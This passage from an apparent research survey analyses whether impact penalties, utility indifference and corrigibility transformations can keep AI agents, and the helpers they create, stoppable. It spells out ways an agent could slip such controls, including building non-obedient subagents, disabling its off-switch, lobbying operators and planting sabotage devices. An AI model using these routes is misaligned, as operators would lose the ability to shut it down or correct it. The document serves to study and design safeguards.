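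Assuming that failures are independent simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is probably false. If all 1,000 helpers run the same code, they may share the same flaw. The chance of any failure could then be as low as 0.1%, but all of them would fail together. If instead no two helpers ever fail together, a 0.1% failure rate for each makes it certain that exactly one will fail. The chance of at least one failure could therefore be anywhere from 0.1% to 100% if we know only the individual rate.

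The failure rate may also change over time. Operators who discover an early failure can repair the design and make later creations safer, but selection can raise the rate. Suppose the AI tries ten candidates for each helper and keeps the one that makes the most deliveries, and that a candidate that ignores its limits always wins. The chance of a bad helper then rises from 0.1% to about 1% per creation, and at least one failure over 1,000 creations is almost certain.

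Outside checks can offset much of this risk. If operators catch 99% of bad helpers before they do or create anything, and their misses are random, the 63% falls to about 1%. Misses are less likely to be random if the AI selects helpers for passing the checks.

Nayebi bounds the probability that an assistant fails in his one-round game, based on how well it has learned. The assistant fails if it lies, doesn't wait for the human, or takes an action with a larger impact than it should. The probability of failure is at most K(ε₁ + 4ε₂), where ε₁ is how far the assistant's plan falls short of the best one, ε₂ is the largest gap between the learned goal and the true goal, and K depends on how strongly the design ranks some goals above others. With K = 1 and both errors at 0.002, the bound is 1%.

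This game does not include created agents. If a bound of the same form held for each creation, keeping the total risk over 1,000 creations to 1% would require errors about a thousand times smaller than for a single creation at the same risk. The theorem also requires ε₂ to cover every possible history, including those that never came up in training. Ordinary tests can't establish this because they measure average error on familiar cases.

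### The requirements

A proof that settles the question for AI systems people might actually build would need all of the following:

1. **A definition of creation.** It says which actions create an agent, and how it treats hiring, copying and self-modification.
2. **An environment class.** It contains the worlds in which people would use the AI, and the AI's descendants can't push the world out of it.
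3. **Performance.** The AI reaches a level that an inert machine can't, and preferably one that requires helpers.
4. **Inheritance.** The constraint passes from each agent to every agent it creates, without a limit on the number of generations.
5. **Tolerance of learning error.** The total risk stays acceptable when agents learn their goals imperfectly and create many others.
6. **A buildable recipe.** Engineers can follow it with the computing power and materials they have.

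## Penalties on impact, and how a subagent cancels them

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own power, more than some reference course of action would. It appeals to people worried about created agents because whatever a helper changed would count against its maker, without anyone having to define "subagent".

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, introduce the idea with a vase and an omelette. An agent that has to cross a room quickly will walk through a vase that stands in its way, and an agent that has to make an omelette will break eggs. Both acts are irreversible, but only the broken vase is avoidable. A strict rule against irreversible acts would forbid the omelette however much people wanted it. A penalty is more flexible. At each step the agent receives

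r − β · d(actual state, baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the actual state is from a baseline state, and β sets how heavily the difference counts. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the moment saved by breaking the vase but not the value of the omelette. The designers have to choose a baseline and a way of measuring distance, and both choices affect what a subagent can get away with.

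### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, which works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise, using the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

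The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline the customer gets the sushi, but the agent can have a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. Suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. Its best plan is to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

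The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, whatever happened earlier.

Comparing outcomes only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the new baseline already includes the breakage. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compares this with what it predicts would happen if it did nothing throughout.

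### Measuring what an agent could do

The simplest distance is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. But an agent that has broken one vase can't get back, so it already pays the full penalty and may as well break another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which goes through every state the world could be in and adds up how much harder the agent has made it to get there:

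d = (1/N) Σₛ max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(now, s), 0)

Here N is the number of states, and reach(x, s) is 1 if x is the state s and is multiplied by a discount factor for each step needed to get from x to s. Breaking a hundred vases puts far more states out of reach than breaking one. The "max" means only losses count, so an agent isn't penalized for becoming able to reach more states.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. The designers supply some auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent isn't meant to pursue but whose attainability it keeps track of. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

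PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward becomes R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s). The designers choose λ, and SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warehouse AI has three auxiliary goals, and that doing nothing would leave it able to earn 10, 20 and 20 on them. Renting a server would raise these to 15, 20 and 25. The penalty is 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 and the scale is 50, so with λ = 0.67 the AI loses about 0.13 of a reward for renting the server.

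The auxiliary goals can be random. Nobody can write down the right goal, but an agent that becomes less able to pursue one goal tends to become less able to pursue others. An agent stuck in a corner, for example, is worse at nearly everything. So an agent that stays able to pursue many random goals has probably stayed able to pursue the right one, if people later manage to specify it. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, five random goals were enough.

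Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses so that the penalty covers an agent that avoids shutdown. An agent about to be switched off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so hiding from its operators raises its abilities compared with doing nothing. If only losses counted, hiding would not be penalised.

They tested this in five small grid worlds. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase and put it back on a belt, or block a pallet that was moving towards a person. Of the seven agents they compared, only the full version, with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and penalties for both gains and losses, passed all five tests. With the inaction baseline it put the vase back, and with penalties only for losses it disabled the off-switch. The version without rollouts also disabled the off-switch, because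 the penalty measured one step ahead was very small. With their discount factor of 0.996 and a reward of 1 for each step spent switched on, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though waiting any longer would end in shutdown.

These results provide good evidence about crates and vases but none about subagents, because the agent had only five actions (four moves and doing nothing) and couldn't build a helper.

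### The teleporting helper

Armstrong gave his agents the means to build subagents. In *Appendix*, a 2020 forum post on how a subagent could get powerful, a robot has to reach a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Every three squares, an alcove in the wall contains a teleporter, and a robot that steps into one can teleport anywhere from then on. Gaining this ability counts as becoming powerful. To discourage robots from gaining it, the designers use a single auxiliary goal, a reward of 1 for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting.

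The robot, A, starts two moves from a teleporter, so it could be on the red button in three. Armstrong leaves the discount factor as a symbol, but if it is 0.9, A's ability to earn the red-button reward is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A step closer to the teleporter would raise this to 0.81, for a penalty of about 0.08 before weighting, and a step away would lower it to about 0.66, for a penalty of about 0.07. So far the penalty works as intended. If the weight is high enough, A zigzags along the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, without entering one.

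Now suppose that parts for a second robot are lying beside A. The construction then goes as follows.

1. A builds the second robot, SA, without moving from its square. A's quickest way to the red button is still to walk two squares and teleport, so its ability stays at 0.73 and it pays nothing.
2. When SA is ready, A stops acting for good. Under the stepwise baseline this costs nothing, whatever SA does.
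3. SA walks into a teleporter, gains the power to go anywhere and teleports to the blue button. A gets its reward, because the reward is for a robot on the button, not for A in particular.

A comes out ahead whenever walking to the blue button would take over three turns longer than building SA.

SA can also keep A's measured ability steady directly. For example, it could commit to teleporting A to the red button two turns after A asks, and then dismantle A. The penalty depends on what A could do, so A's measured power stays about the same even though A never asks. The warehouse AI could do the same with money if its helper opened an account of its own and promised to pay the AI, on request, exactly what the AI could have spent before.

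A could have been penalized for this only while it was building SA. If SA had been able to get A to the red button sooner from the moment it was switched on, A's ability would have jumped and A would have been penalized. Armstrong explains how A can avoid this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), which summarizes his series of posts on the problem. A assembles SA without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then whatever A likes, and attaches the legs last. If the penalty is calculated only one step ahead, A's prospects are the same at every stage.

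Rollouts help because if A has to predict the next twenty turns, its prediction includes what SA will do in them, so SA has to keep A's ability at the old level throughout. SA can't behave well in the predicted future and badly in the real one, because A does nothing in both and SA can't tell them apart. This works only if "doing nothing" means the same thing in the rollout as in the baseline. Otherwise A can take a real action that it never takes in the rollout, and SA can treat that action as the signal that it is free. When the definitions match, Armstrong treats the rollout version as equivalent to the inaction baseline from the moment SA exists.

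### What the inaction baseline still allows

Armstrong studies that baseline in a different grid. The blue button again gives the reward, the red button is the auxiliary goal, and A starts eight moves from the red button. At first he penalises only gains in ability, so A is penalised whenever its ability to reach the red button rises above its starting value of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The short route to the blue button goes close to the red one, so to avoid any penalty A has to take a winding corridor of 28 moves, which makes its reward worth about 0.05. SA can take the short route in nine moves, for a reward of about 0.39. So A should build SA if it can do so in fewer than 19 turns without incurring a penalty.

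On its way, SA comes within one move of the red button. The value would be 0.9 if the formula used SA's abilities, but it uses A's, and A is still eight moves away.

This depends on A not controlling SA. If A could tell SA to go south and SA obeyed, A's ability would rise to 0.9 and A would be penalized. A penalty meant to limit an agent's impact therefore gives it a reason to build helpers that don't take its orders, which are about the worst kind to encourage if a shutdown button is to work.

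The penalty still limits SA somewhat. If SA headed for the red button, A could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so A's measured ability would climb towards 1 and the penalty would return. SA is therefore only barred from going to the button, whereas A was barred from even being able to reach it. This weaker rule might be enough if the auxiliary goals covered everything people cared about, but they are random because nobody can write such a list.

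Penalising losses of ability as well makes the construction harder. Suppose there is only one set of legs, and A gives them to SA. A can no longer reach the red button and is penalised for the loss, unless SA will carry out A's orders. So SA has to be obedient enough to keep A's ability from falling but slow enough to keep it from rising, for instance by always needing eight turns to reach the red button. With many auxiliary goals, SA would have to satisfy many such conditions at once. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could manage this, and he points out that the penalty needn't be zero. Almost anything useful will incur some penalty, so SA only has to incur a smaller one than the alternatives.

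### A penalty that points at one agent

Both examples arise because the Q-values in the formula are A's, so the penalty limits what A could do rather than what happens in the world. A reader suggested that SA would need special commitments to balance A's abilities. Armstrong replied that SA can have exactly the same goal as A, including the penalty, because the goal still means "don't let A become too powerful" when SA has it. This is a direct failure of inheritance, since A can pass on its constraint word for word and SA is still hardly constrained.

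The designers could try adding SA's abilities to the formula, but that brings back the problem of defining a subagent. The trick also doesn't require a subagent. If A could lock its own steering, it could walk straight past the red button, because it would be unable to turn and reach it. More generally, Armstrong says that an agent can evade any penalty on its future options by restricting those options itself. So a rewritten version of A could escape the penalty just as SA does.

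When A and its subagent SA work together for an auxiliary goal, they can achieve at least as much as A can while SA follows its own program. So if the penalty is for having too little power, the pair's penalty can't be higher than A's, and keeping A's penalty low keeps the pair's low too. If the penalty is for having too much power, A's penalty doesn't limit the pair's, and it can be zero while the pair's power keeps growing.

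Armstrong uses this to classify penalties under the inaction baseline. Subagents don't neutralise penalties that refer only to the world, or penalties for losses in the agent's power. They mostly neutralise penalties for gains in its power. Under the stepwise baseline they neutralise all three kinds, because A can always do nothing. Armstrong also judges three particular designs, including his own earlier proposal, twenty billion questions, which penalises changes in a very long list of facts about the world, whoever causes them.

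| Penalty | What it tries to limit | Can A build SA without a penalty? | Does SA neutralise it? (inaction baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in a long list of facts | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Loss of A's ability to reach states | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Any change in A's ability to serve goals | Probably | Mostly |

Both penalties with a "No" verdict have other problems. Relative reachability requires SA to leave A able to reach about as many states as before, but it doesn't require SA to obey a shutdown button. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent with this penalty disabled its own off-switch, because staying switched on doesn't reduce what it can reach. Twenty billion questions does constrain SA, because it penalizes a change in the world equally whoever makes it. But it is hard to get useful work out of an agent that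 is penalized for every change. Armstrong says that the impact measures he designed worked only in narrow circumstances and took tricks to get anything useful out of them. This makes the performance clause of any existence proof harder to satisfy.

Subagents weaken two measures that designers introduced to solve other problems. The stepwise baseline is meant to stop agents from undoing their own good work, as they do under the inaction baseline, but it is also the baseline under which a subagent most easily escapes the penalty. Penalties on gains in power are meant to keep agents from resisting shutdown, and a subagent mostly neutralises them.

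### Turner's replies

Commenting on the teleporter example, Turner called this problem the primary remaining open challenge in measuring impact, and likened it to a flaw in one design rather than in the whole idea. A reader asked who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and suspected that a robust penalty would need a complicated notion of accountability. Turner answered that responsibility is a red herring, and that simple measures had already scaled well to complex environments. He later said on AXRP that a single auxiliary goal was enough in some fairly large environments. But this evidence concerns accidental side effects, and an agent trying to get around a penalty is a harder test.

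In February 2020 he proposed a redesign. Agents usually gain power in order to serve their own goal better, so he dropped the separate auxiliary goals and penalised the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal, R. He then made three further changes. He removed the immediate reward from the comparison, so that the agent could earn reward now as long as it didn't gain power for later. He stopped penalising losses. And he changed the scale, so that the penalty wouldn't fade as the agent grew stronger. The result is

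λ · max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(now) − Q(now, ∅))

where V is the most R-reward the agent could expect to earn from a given point on, and Q(now, ∅) is the most it could expect if it did nothing for one step first.

This blocks the original trick. In the teleporter world, when SA heads for the blue button, it makes the blue-button reward easier for A to get, since A only has to wait. To keep A's measured ability low, SA must also reduce the reward that A built it to collect.

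But A can still get around the redesigned penalty in a new way, which a commenter, Ofer, noticed first and Armstrong then worked out. Suppose A can finish SA on turn 10. A programs SA so that, if it is finished on turn 10, it holds A back for one turn and then pursues R at full power, and if it is finished on turn 11, it pursues R immediately. At each turn before that, A can either continue building or pause. SA starts pursuing R at the same moment in both cases, so the two choices have the same value and building incurs no penalty. Afterwards A does nothing, without penalty, as before.

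Turner conceded that the problem had survived all his other improvements, which he considered some, but not strong, evidence that it was harder than the rest. People had often told him that some flaw doomed the method, and each time it had turned out to be a fixable design choice, so he expected the same again. This track record counts for something, but the earlier flaws had little in common, whereas this one has returned in each version that compares acting with doing nothing. Armstrong added that the problem comes from an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, and Turner said he basically agreed.

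The redesign has also had very little testing. In the off-switch grid world, the agent disables the switch when λ is 1 or less under the original one-step version, but only when λ is 0.125 or less under the new one. A critic objected that nobody had tried the new version anywhere else, and that it can't prevent ordinary side effects even in principle, because breaking a vase doesn't make an agent any better at its own goal.

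When Turner finished his series of posts in 2020, he put the chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists at 25%. He gave 65% to the more modest claim that some version of his method solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks with agents less capable than people. By his 2021 AXRP interview, he had largely given up the more ambitious hope. Even if developers could reliably control how much impact an agent has, he expected competing companies to allow too much. He also thought his method could help with off-switches in fairly narrow settings, but that nobody should call a capable agent corrigible just because it has an impact penalty.

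### Work since 2024

Recent papers have developed impact penalties in other ways but left this loophole largely open. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline partly because it guarantees that not acting incurs no penalty. That is sensible for a robot that might knock things over, but the same guarantee lets A avoid further penalties by doing nothing once it has built SA. Nayebi uses an extension of attainable utility preservation as one of five ranked goals, so at least the safety of his design doesn't depend on the penalty alone.

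*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses side effects that several agents cause together. A supervising process knows the penalty function and penalises the agents for harm from their joint actions. This is closer to what the warehouse needs because the penalty isn't tied to one agent's abilities. But the method starts from a known set of agents, which wouldn't include the program on the rented server.

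*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) makes the most substantial revision. It replaces the agent's own Q-values with scores from outside overseers, such as smaller AI models, and penalises an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. An overseer that recognised a half-built helper could object to it even if the agent's own abilities hadn't changed. The penalty's weight rises after each harmful outcome and falls after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a target the user sets. In code-editing tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misbehaving.

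Their guarantee assumes that once the agent becomes cautious enough, harm eventually stops. That assumption can fail if the agent has already released an independent helper. The penalty would rise until the agent chose only the default, but the helper would keep acting.

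## Making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button

Utility indifference is meant to remove an agent's reason to avoid shutdown by making a press of the button worth exactly as much to the agent as no press. An impact penalty leaves that reason in place and is meant to discourage the agent from acting on it. Armstrong suggested utility indifference in a 2010 report. The article *Utility indifference* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, calls this the first technical proposal for any part of the corrigibility problem.

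The agent pursues its normal goal until somebody presses the button, and its shutdown goal afterwards. A fixed reward for shutting down wouldn't keep the agent from meddling with the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such a reward gives the agent a reason to prevent a press if it is too low and to cause one if it is too high. Designers also can't set the right reward in advance, because the agent's prospects change. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from being switched off.

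### The correction term

Utility indifference makes the agent work out the payment itself. Let a be the action it takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and let U_N and U_S be its scores on the normal goal and the shutdown goal. Its overall utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a], and E stands for the expected value. The first part of f pays the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed. The second part takes away what it expects to score on the shutdown goal. After a press, the agent therefore expects exactly what it would have expected without one.

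Suppose the warehouse AI is about to build a helper, and take these invented numbers. A helper with no stop function would make 100 deliveries, and adding a stop function would take as much work as one delivery. The shutdown goal scores 0 if everything stops and −1,000 if the helper keeps running. The AI could also put the same amount of work into talking the operator out of pressing the button.

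| Plan | Chance of a press | Normal goal, if no press | Shutdown goal, if pressed | Expected value without correction | Correction | Expected value with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppable helper | 50% | 99 | 0 | 49.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Stoppable helper, and talk to the operator | 1% | 98 | 0 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Unstoppable helper | 50% | 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 1,100 | 100 |

Without the correction, the AI manipulates the operator but builds a helper that can stop. The correction removes its reason to manipulate anyone, but also makes building the unstoppable helper its best plan. If the operator then presses the button, the AI loses 1,000 because the helper keeps running, and gets a correction of 1,100, for a total of 100. If the runaway helper were ten times worse, the loss would be 10,000 and the correction 10,100, so the total would still be 100. If adding the stop function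 didn't lower the AI's total, both helpers would be worth 100 and the AI would be indifferent between them.

### What the 2015 paper proved and conceded

Soares and colleagues prove this in a model with three steps: the agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. An agent with the corrected utility shuts down after a press. Until then, it behaves exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and is sure nobody will press the button. It won't sacrifice anything to change the chance of a press, but it also won't accept even a tiny loss to make its helpers stoppable. In their construction example, the AI would leave the stop function out of the heavy machinery's software to save a moment of computing time.

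They concede that the scheme fails their fourth requirement entirely, because that requirement conflicts with the fifth. If the agent has to act exactly like a maximiser of the normal goal until the button is pressed, it has to take any action that helps the normal goal slightly, even one that ruins the shutdown goal. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, which leads it to take bad gambles.

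Arbital attributes this to the minus sign in front of the shutdown goal, because anything that damages that goal also raises the correction. The same applies when an AI rewrites itself. Deleting its shutdown function would be disastrous in the worlds where someone presses the button, but the correction makes up for that, so the AI has no reason to keep the function.

The corrected agent may also build devices that press the button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches the toss. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected score given no press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought a different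 way of reasoning about hypotheticals might fix this, but that the problem with helpers would be harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent indifferent between shutting down and continuing may still evade shutdown for a trivial benefit. In the paper's games, an AI has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. It always obeys a shutdown order, and its reward for shutting down equals the reward it expected from continuing, but it can avoid the place where people can give the order. If avoiding that place carries a trivial penalty, the faulty AI stays within reach, and a sensible operator can expect to gain 0.9 per game. If avoiding it brings a trivial benefit, the faulty AI gets away, the operator loses 50 in one game out of twenty, and no strategy gives the operator a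 positive expected result.

Carey thinks the benefit is as realistic as the cost, since an AI might find another use for the button's hardware. He applies the same reasoning to subagents. Telling the AI to defer to people whenever it is indifferent doesn't help either, because it is always indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative. It would defer on everything and lose its autonomy.

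### Cutting the link to the button

In Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, the failure appears in a causal diagram, where arrows show what influences what:

first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility

The AI makes both decisions. "Shutdown" means that the AI and all its subagents have stopped, so the AI can decide to obey and still not cause a shutdown if its first decision created a subagent that won't stop.

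Under utility indifference, the AI makes its first decision as if the human will never ask it to shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that this makes the AI behave safely if several conditions hold. One condition is that the AI can still obey a later shutdown request, no matter what it does first in pursuit of its normal goal. This condition excludes the program on the rented server by assumption.

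They compare this with causal indifference, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. The AI imagines two worlds, one in which something outside its control sets the request to "carry on" and one in which it sets the request to "shut down". It then chooses the plan that maximises

E[U_N | do(carry on)] + E[U_S | do(shut down)]

Here "do" means that the request is fixed from outside, whatever the AI did beforehand. This removes the arrow from the first decision to the request, so the AI gains nothing by influencing the operator. But what happens in the shutdown world still counts toward the AI's score, because no correction compensates for it. In the warehouse, building the stoppable helper scores 99 + 0 = 99, building it and also talking to the operator scores 98, and building the unstoppable helper scores 100 − 1,000 = −900. The AI therefore builds the stoppable helper and does not talk to the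 operator.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference requires only that some obedient plan exists, the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, and a human notices when shutdown is needed. This is an improvement for created agents. The size of the penalty also gives a kind of answer to how much an agent should give up to keep its helpers stoppable. Suppose a less reliable stop function fails once in 1,000 presses but saves one delivery. The AI will choose the reliable one only if the penalty is greater than the value of 1,000 deliveries. That threshold stays the same however rarely people press the button, because the formula doesn't include the probability of a press.

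The formula still depends on a definition of "shutdown" that covers every helper and every helper's helper. Carey and Everitt note that switching a system off may achieve nothing if it has outsourced its work, and that researchers have paid little attention to defining shutdown. They also give an example in which an AI of either kind manipulates its operator because its normal goal rewards the manipulation itself.

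Arbital also raises the suspicion that an agent treating a button press as uncaused can't account for the circumstances that usually accompany one. For example, if the operator mostly presses the button when a forklift is on fire, the agent might prepare its helpers to stop only when nothing is burning.

Carey and Everitt also propose making the shutdown of the AI and its subagents a strict constraint, along with two others: the human must notice when shutdown is needed, and shutting down must never do harm. The last two constraints refer to the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt admit that anyone who had this function would have much less need for a shutdown button.

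### The car factory with a second assembly line

Holtman keeps the correction but calculates it differently. The 2015 version asks what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, which has no defined answer when the agent is certain that someone will. His version starts from the state of the world, x, at the moment of the press:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

V_N(x) is the total discounted reward that an agent with the normal goal would collect from then on, and V_S(x) is the same total for an agent with the goal that applies after the button press.

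Suppose the car factory never closes and the discount factor is 0.9, so a steady reward of 1 a step is worth 10 in total. Making petrol cars at 20 a step would be worth 200 if nobody pressed the button, while making electric cars at 10 a step is worth 100 after a press. The agent therefore gets a one-time reward of 100 when people press the button, which brings its total back to 200. If it lobbied for a later press, it would make one fewer car and gain nothing. In the simulations, the corrected agent didn't lobby at any lobbying strength Holtman tried.

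But the agent also plans as if the button will never be pressed. In one run, it spent the last step before the press upgrading a petrol line that it never used again. In another, something was going to disable electric car production at step ten, and the agent could have prevented this at step three by building one fewer car. It didn't, and it built nothing after step ten.

To fix this, Holtman adds a second term that deducts 10,000 whenever V_S(x) falls below a set minimum. The agent then has a strong reason to ensure that an agent with the post-press goal could still do tolerably well if it took over now. The deduction doesn't depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With this term, the agent gave up the one car and kept its electric line working.

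He then let the agent build a second assembly line, run by a subagent that could make only petrol cars. The subagent came in two versions that cost the same, one that stopped when the main agent sent it a signal and one that never stopped.

| Main agent | Second line it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full correction | Either | No |
| Full correction and the extra term | Stoppable | No |
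| 90% of the correction, no extra term | Stoppable | A little |

The last agent's design is an alternative to adding the extra term. Because its compensation is incomplete, the agent cares a little about what happens after the press. That concern leads it to avoid the unstoppable line, but also to lobby.

The tie in the second row follows from the formula. In a factory that never closes, two petrol lines are worth 400 before a press. If the second line can't stop, each step after the press brings 10 from electric cars and −20 from unwanted petrol cars, so V_S is −100 and the correction is 500. If it can stop, it makes one more batch before the signal arrives, so V_S is 80 and the correction is 320. In both cases, V_S plus the correction is 400.

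The extra term breaks this tie because −100 is below the minimum of 5. But the term depends only on the total. If the main line's electric cars brought in 30 a step instead of 10, V_S with the unstoppable line would be 100, the extra term would deduct nothing, and the agent would be indifferent again. A company's large, well-behaved business could therefore offset the losses from a fairly bad helper. Raising the minimum would help, but the designers would need to know in advance how well a factory with only stoppable helpers could do.

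Holtman himself points out another gap. A subagent that makes only petrol engines never produces a whole petrol car, so the post-press goal doesn't count its output, and none of his agents has a reason to make it stoppable. He suggests two fixes. One is to penalise any unstoppable subagent, which would require definitions of "subagent" and "stopped". The other is to ensure that parts with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest on the market. In the end, he relies on the expectation that advanced agents will want helpers they can redirect, because they can't be sure which subgoals they will have later.

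That expectation is plausible, but it concerns the agent's control over its subagents rather than people's control over them. After someone presses the button, the agent might be able to send the engine line a stop signal but have no reason to. For subagents, his claim to meet the fourth requirement therefore rests on one simulation and this expectation. This may be why Carey and Everitt, who list his method as a form of utility indifference, say that no algorithm so far meets all the 2015 criteria. The simulated subagent also can build only cars, so the simulation doesn't test a second generation of subagents.

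Holtman's case for successors is much stronger. Suppose the agent rewrites itself to keep making petrol cars after the press. By its original post-press goal, those cars are worth −200. The correction is still 100, because V_S describes what an agent with the original goal would have earned. The total is −100, compared with 200 if the agent keeps its original goal. An unstoppable helper lowers both the real result and V_S, so the loss cancels out, but a rewritten goal lowers only the real result. He proves that the agent will avoid such a rewrite if there is any chance of a press and the alternative is otherwise equivalent. A successor with the same reward function has the same incentive when it builds its own successor.

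### What the agent has to know, and what has to be true

The simulated agent predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of the simulator. Holtman says the proofs also cover agents that learn, if their model of the world is consistent enough. Consistency matters because the compensation has to equal the value the agent expects if the button isn't pressed. If the agent values the same future at 200 when it looks ahead and at 210 when it calculates its compensation, it gains 10 from a press and has a reason to cause one. A neural network that estimated the two values separately would be unlikely to make them exactly equal.

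The method assumes that the sensors reporting the button's state work. It also requires that pressing or disabling the button take the agent some effort or resources. In the simulations, an agent would disable the button if doing so let it make 1% more cars. Holtman thinks designers can usually make disabling the button hard enough, for instance by having the agent treat the button as pressed unless it keeps receiving encrypted permission to continue. The agent would then have to break the encryption or attack the people who send the permission. For the main button, this seems a reasonable answer to the trivial benefits in Carey's games, but the agent could still find it easy to build some helpers without a stop function.

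The agent must also be in an environment where it can keep its reward function. Holtman imagines a cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a large penalty for any change to the reward function, it takes about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent, but too large a penalty would lead it to build defences against meteorites in case an impact changed the function.

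The main proof also assumes that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent contains. Without this assumption, the agent can build a device that checks its reward function and wrecks electric car production if it finds only the post-press goal. The real agent keeps its combined reward function after the press, so the device never goes off. But V_S describes an imaginary agent with only the post-press goal, which would set the device off. This lowers V_S, which raises the correction, so the agent gains from having the button pressed. In the simulations, it built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press. A revised correction prevents this by using an imaginary agent that still contains the combined function but acts on the post-press part.

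Hudson makes a related objection in passing. Some earlier methods work only if the description of the world leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals, and he says Holtman's has a similar problem. Taken literally, the objection isn't quite fair, because Holtman's model puts the agent's reward function inside the world, and the results about successors depend on this. But the rest of the agent's reasoning machinery is still outside it, and the sabotage device shows what can go wrong once the world can respond to what the agent is. An AI that knows it runs on a particular server, and can build things that inspect that server, is in this position. Hudson's own method, which rewards the agent as though it had refused updates even when it accepts them, is meant to work for an agent that knows it exists.

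## Rewarding an agent for building only corrigible agents

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns a goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist correction. Utility indifference compensates an agent for being shut down. Hudson's method instead lets the agent refuse correction. If the agent accepts, it is rewarded as though it had refused, plus a small extra reward. Hudson released the paper in October 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it for 2026, and a revised version followed in August. An extension applies the same idea to agents that the agent creates.

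The method treats shutdown as one kind of goal update, because changing an agent's goal amounts to switching it off and replacing it with a different agent. It covers only updates that people send through designated channels, such as a button, a code phrase or a timer. An agent with the new goal may still resist anyone who tries to change its goal another way, so the designers have to set up enough channels in advance.

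### Four steps to a corrigible goal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warehouse AI has a plan worth 10 by its original goal. It expects the operator to stop it, which would make the plan worth 0. Unplugging the button first would reduce the plan's value by 1, to 9, so the AI unplugs it if it has no other way to avoid the stop. The transformation changes this in four steps.

1. The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so only the reward for the present action counts. That reward is Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that the AI predicts on its original goal if it takes action a in situation s. The AI no longer gains anything later by keeping its goal, but it still unplugs the button, because the prediction for that action is higher.
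2. Every action now comes in two versions. In a₀ the AI refuses any update that arrives, and in a₁ it accepts. Refusing is free and always works, so paying 1 to unplug the button is a waste.
3. Both versions earn the reward for refusing, Q(s, a₀). The AI is now indifferent between refusing and accepting.
4. A small bonus, δ, for accepting breaks the tie.

The finished reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · [i = 1]

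where the bracket is 1 if the AI accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them. With a bonus of 0.1, the AI's options look like this:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Carry out the plan, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
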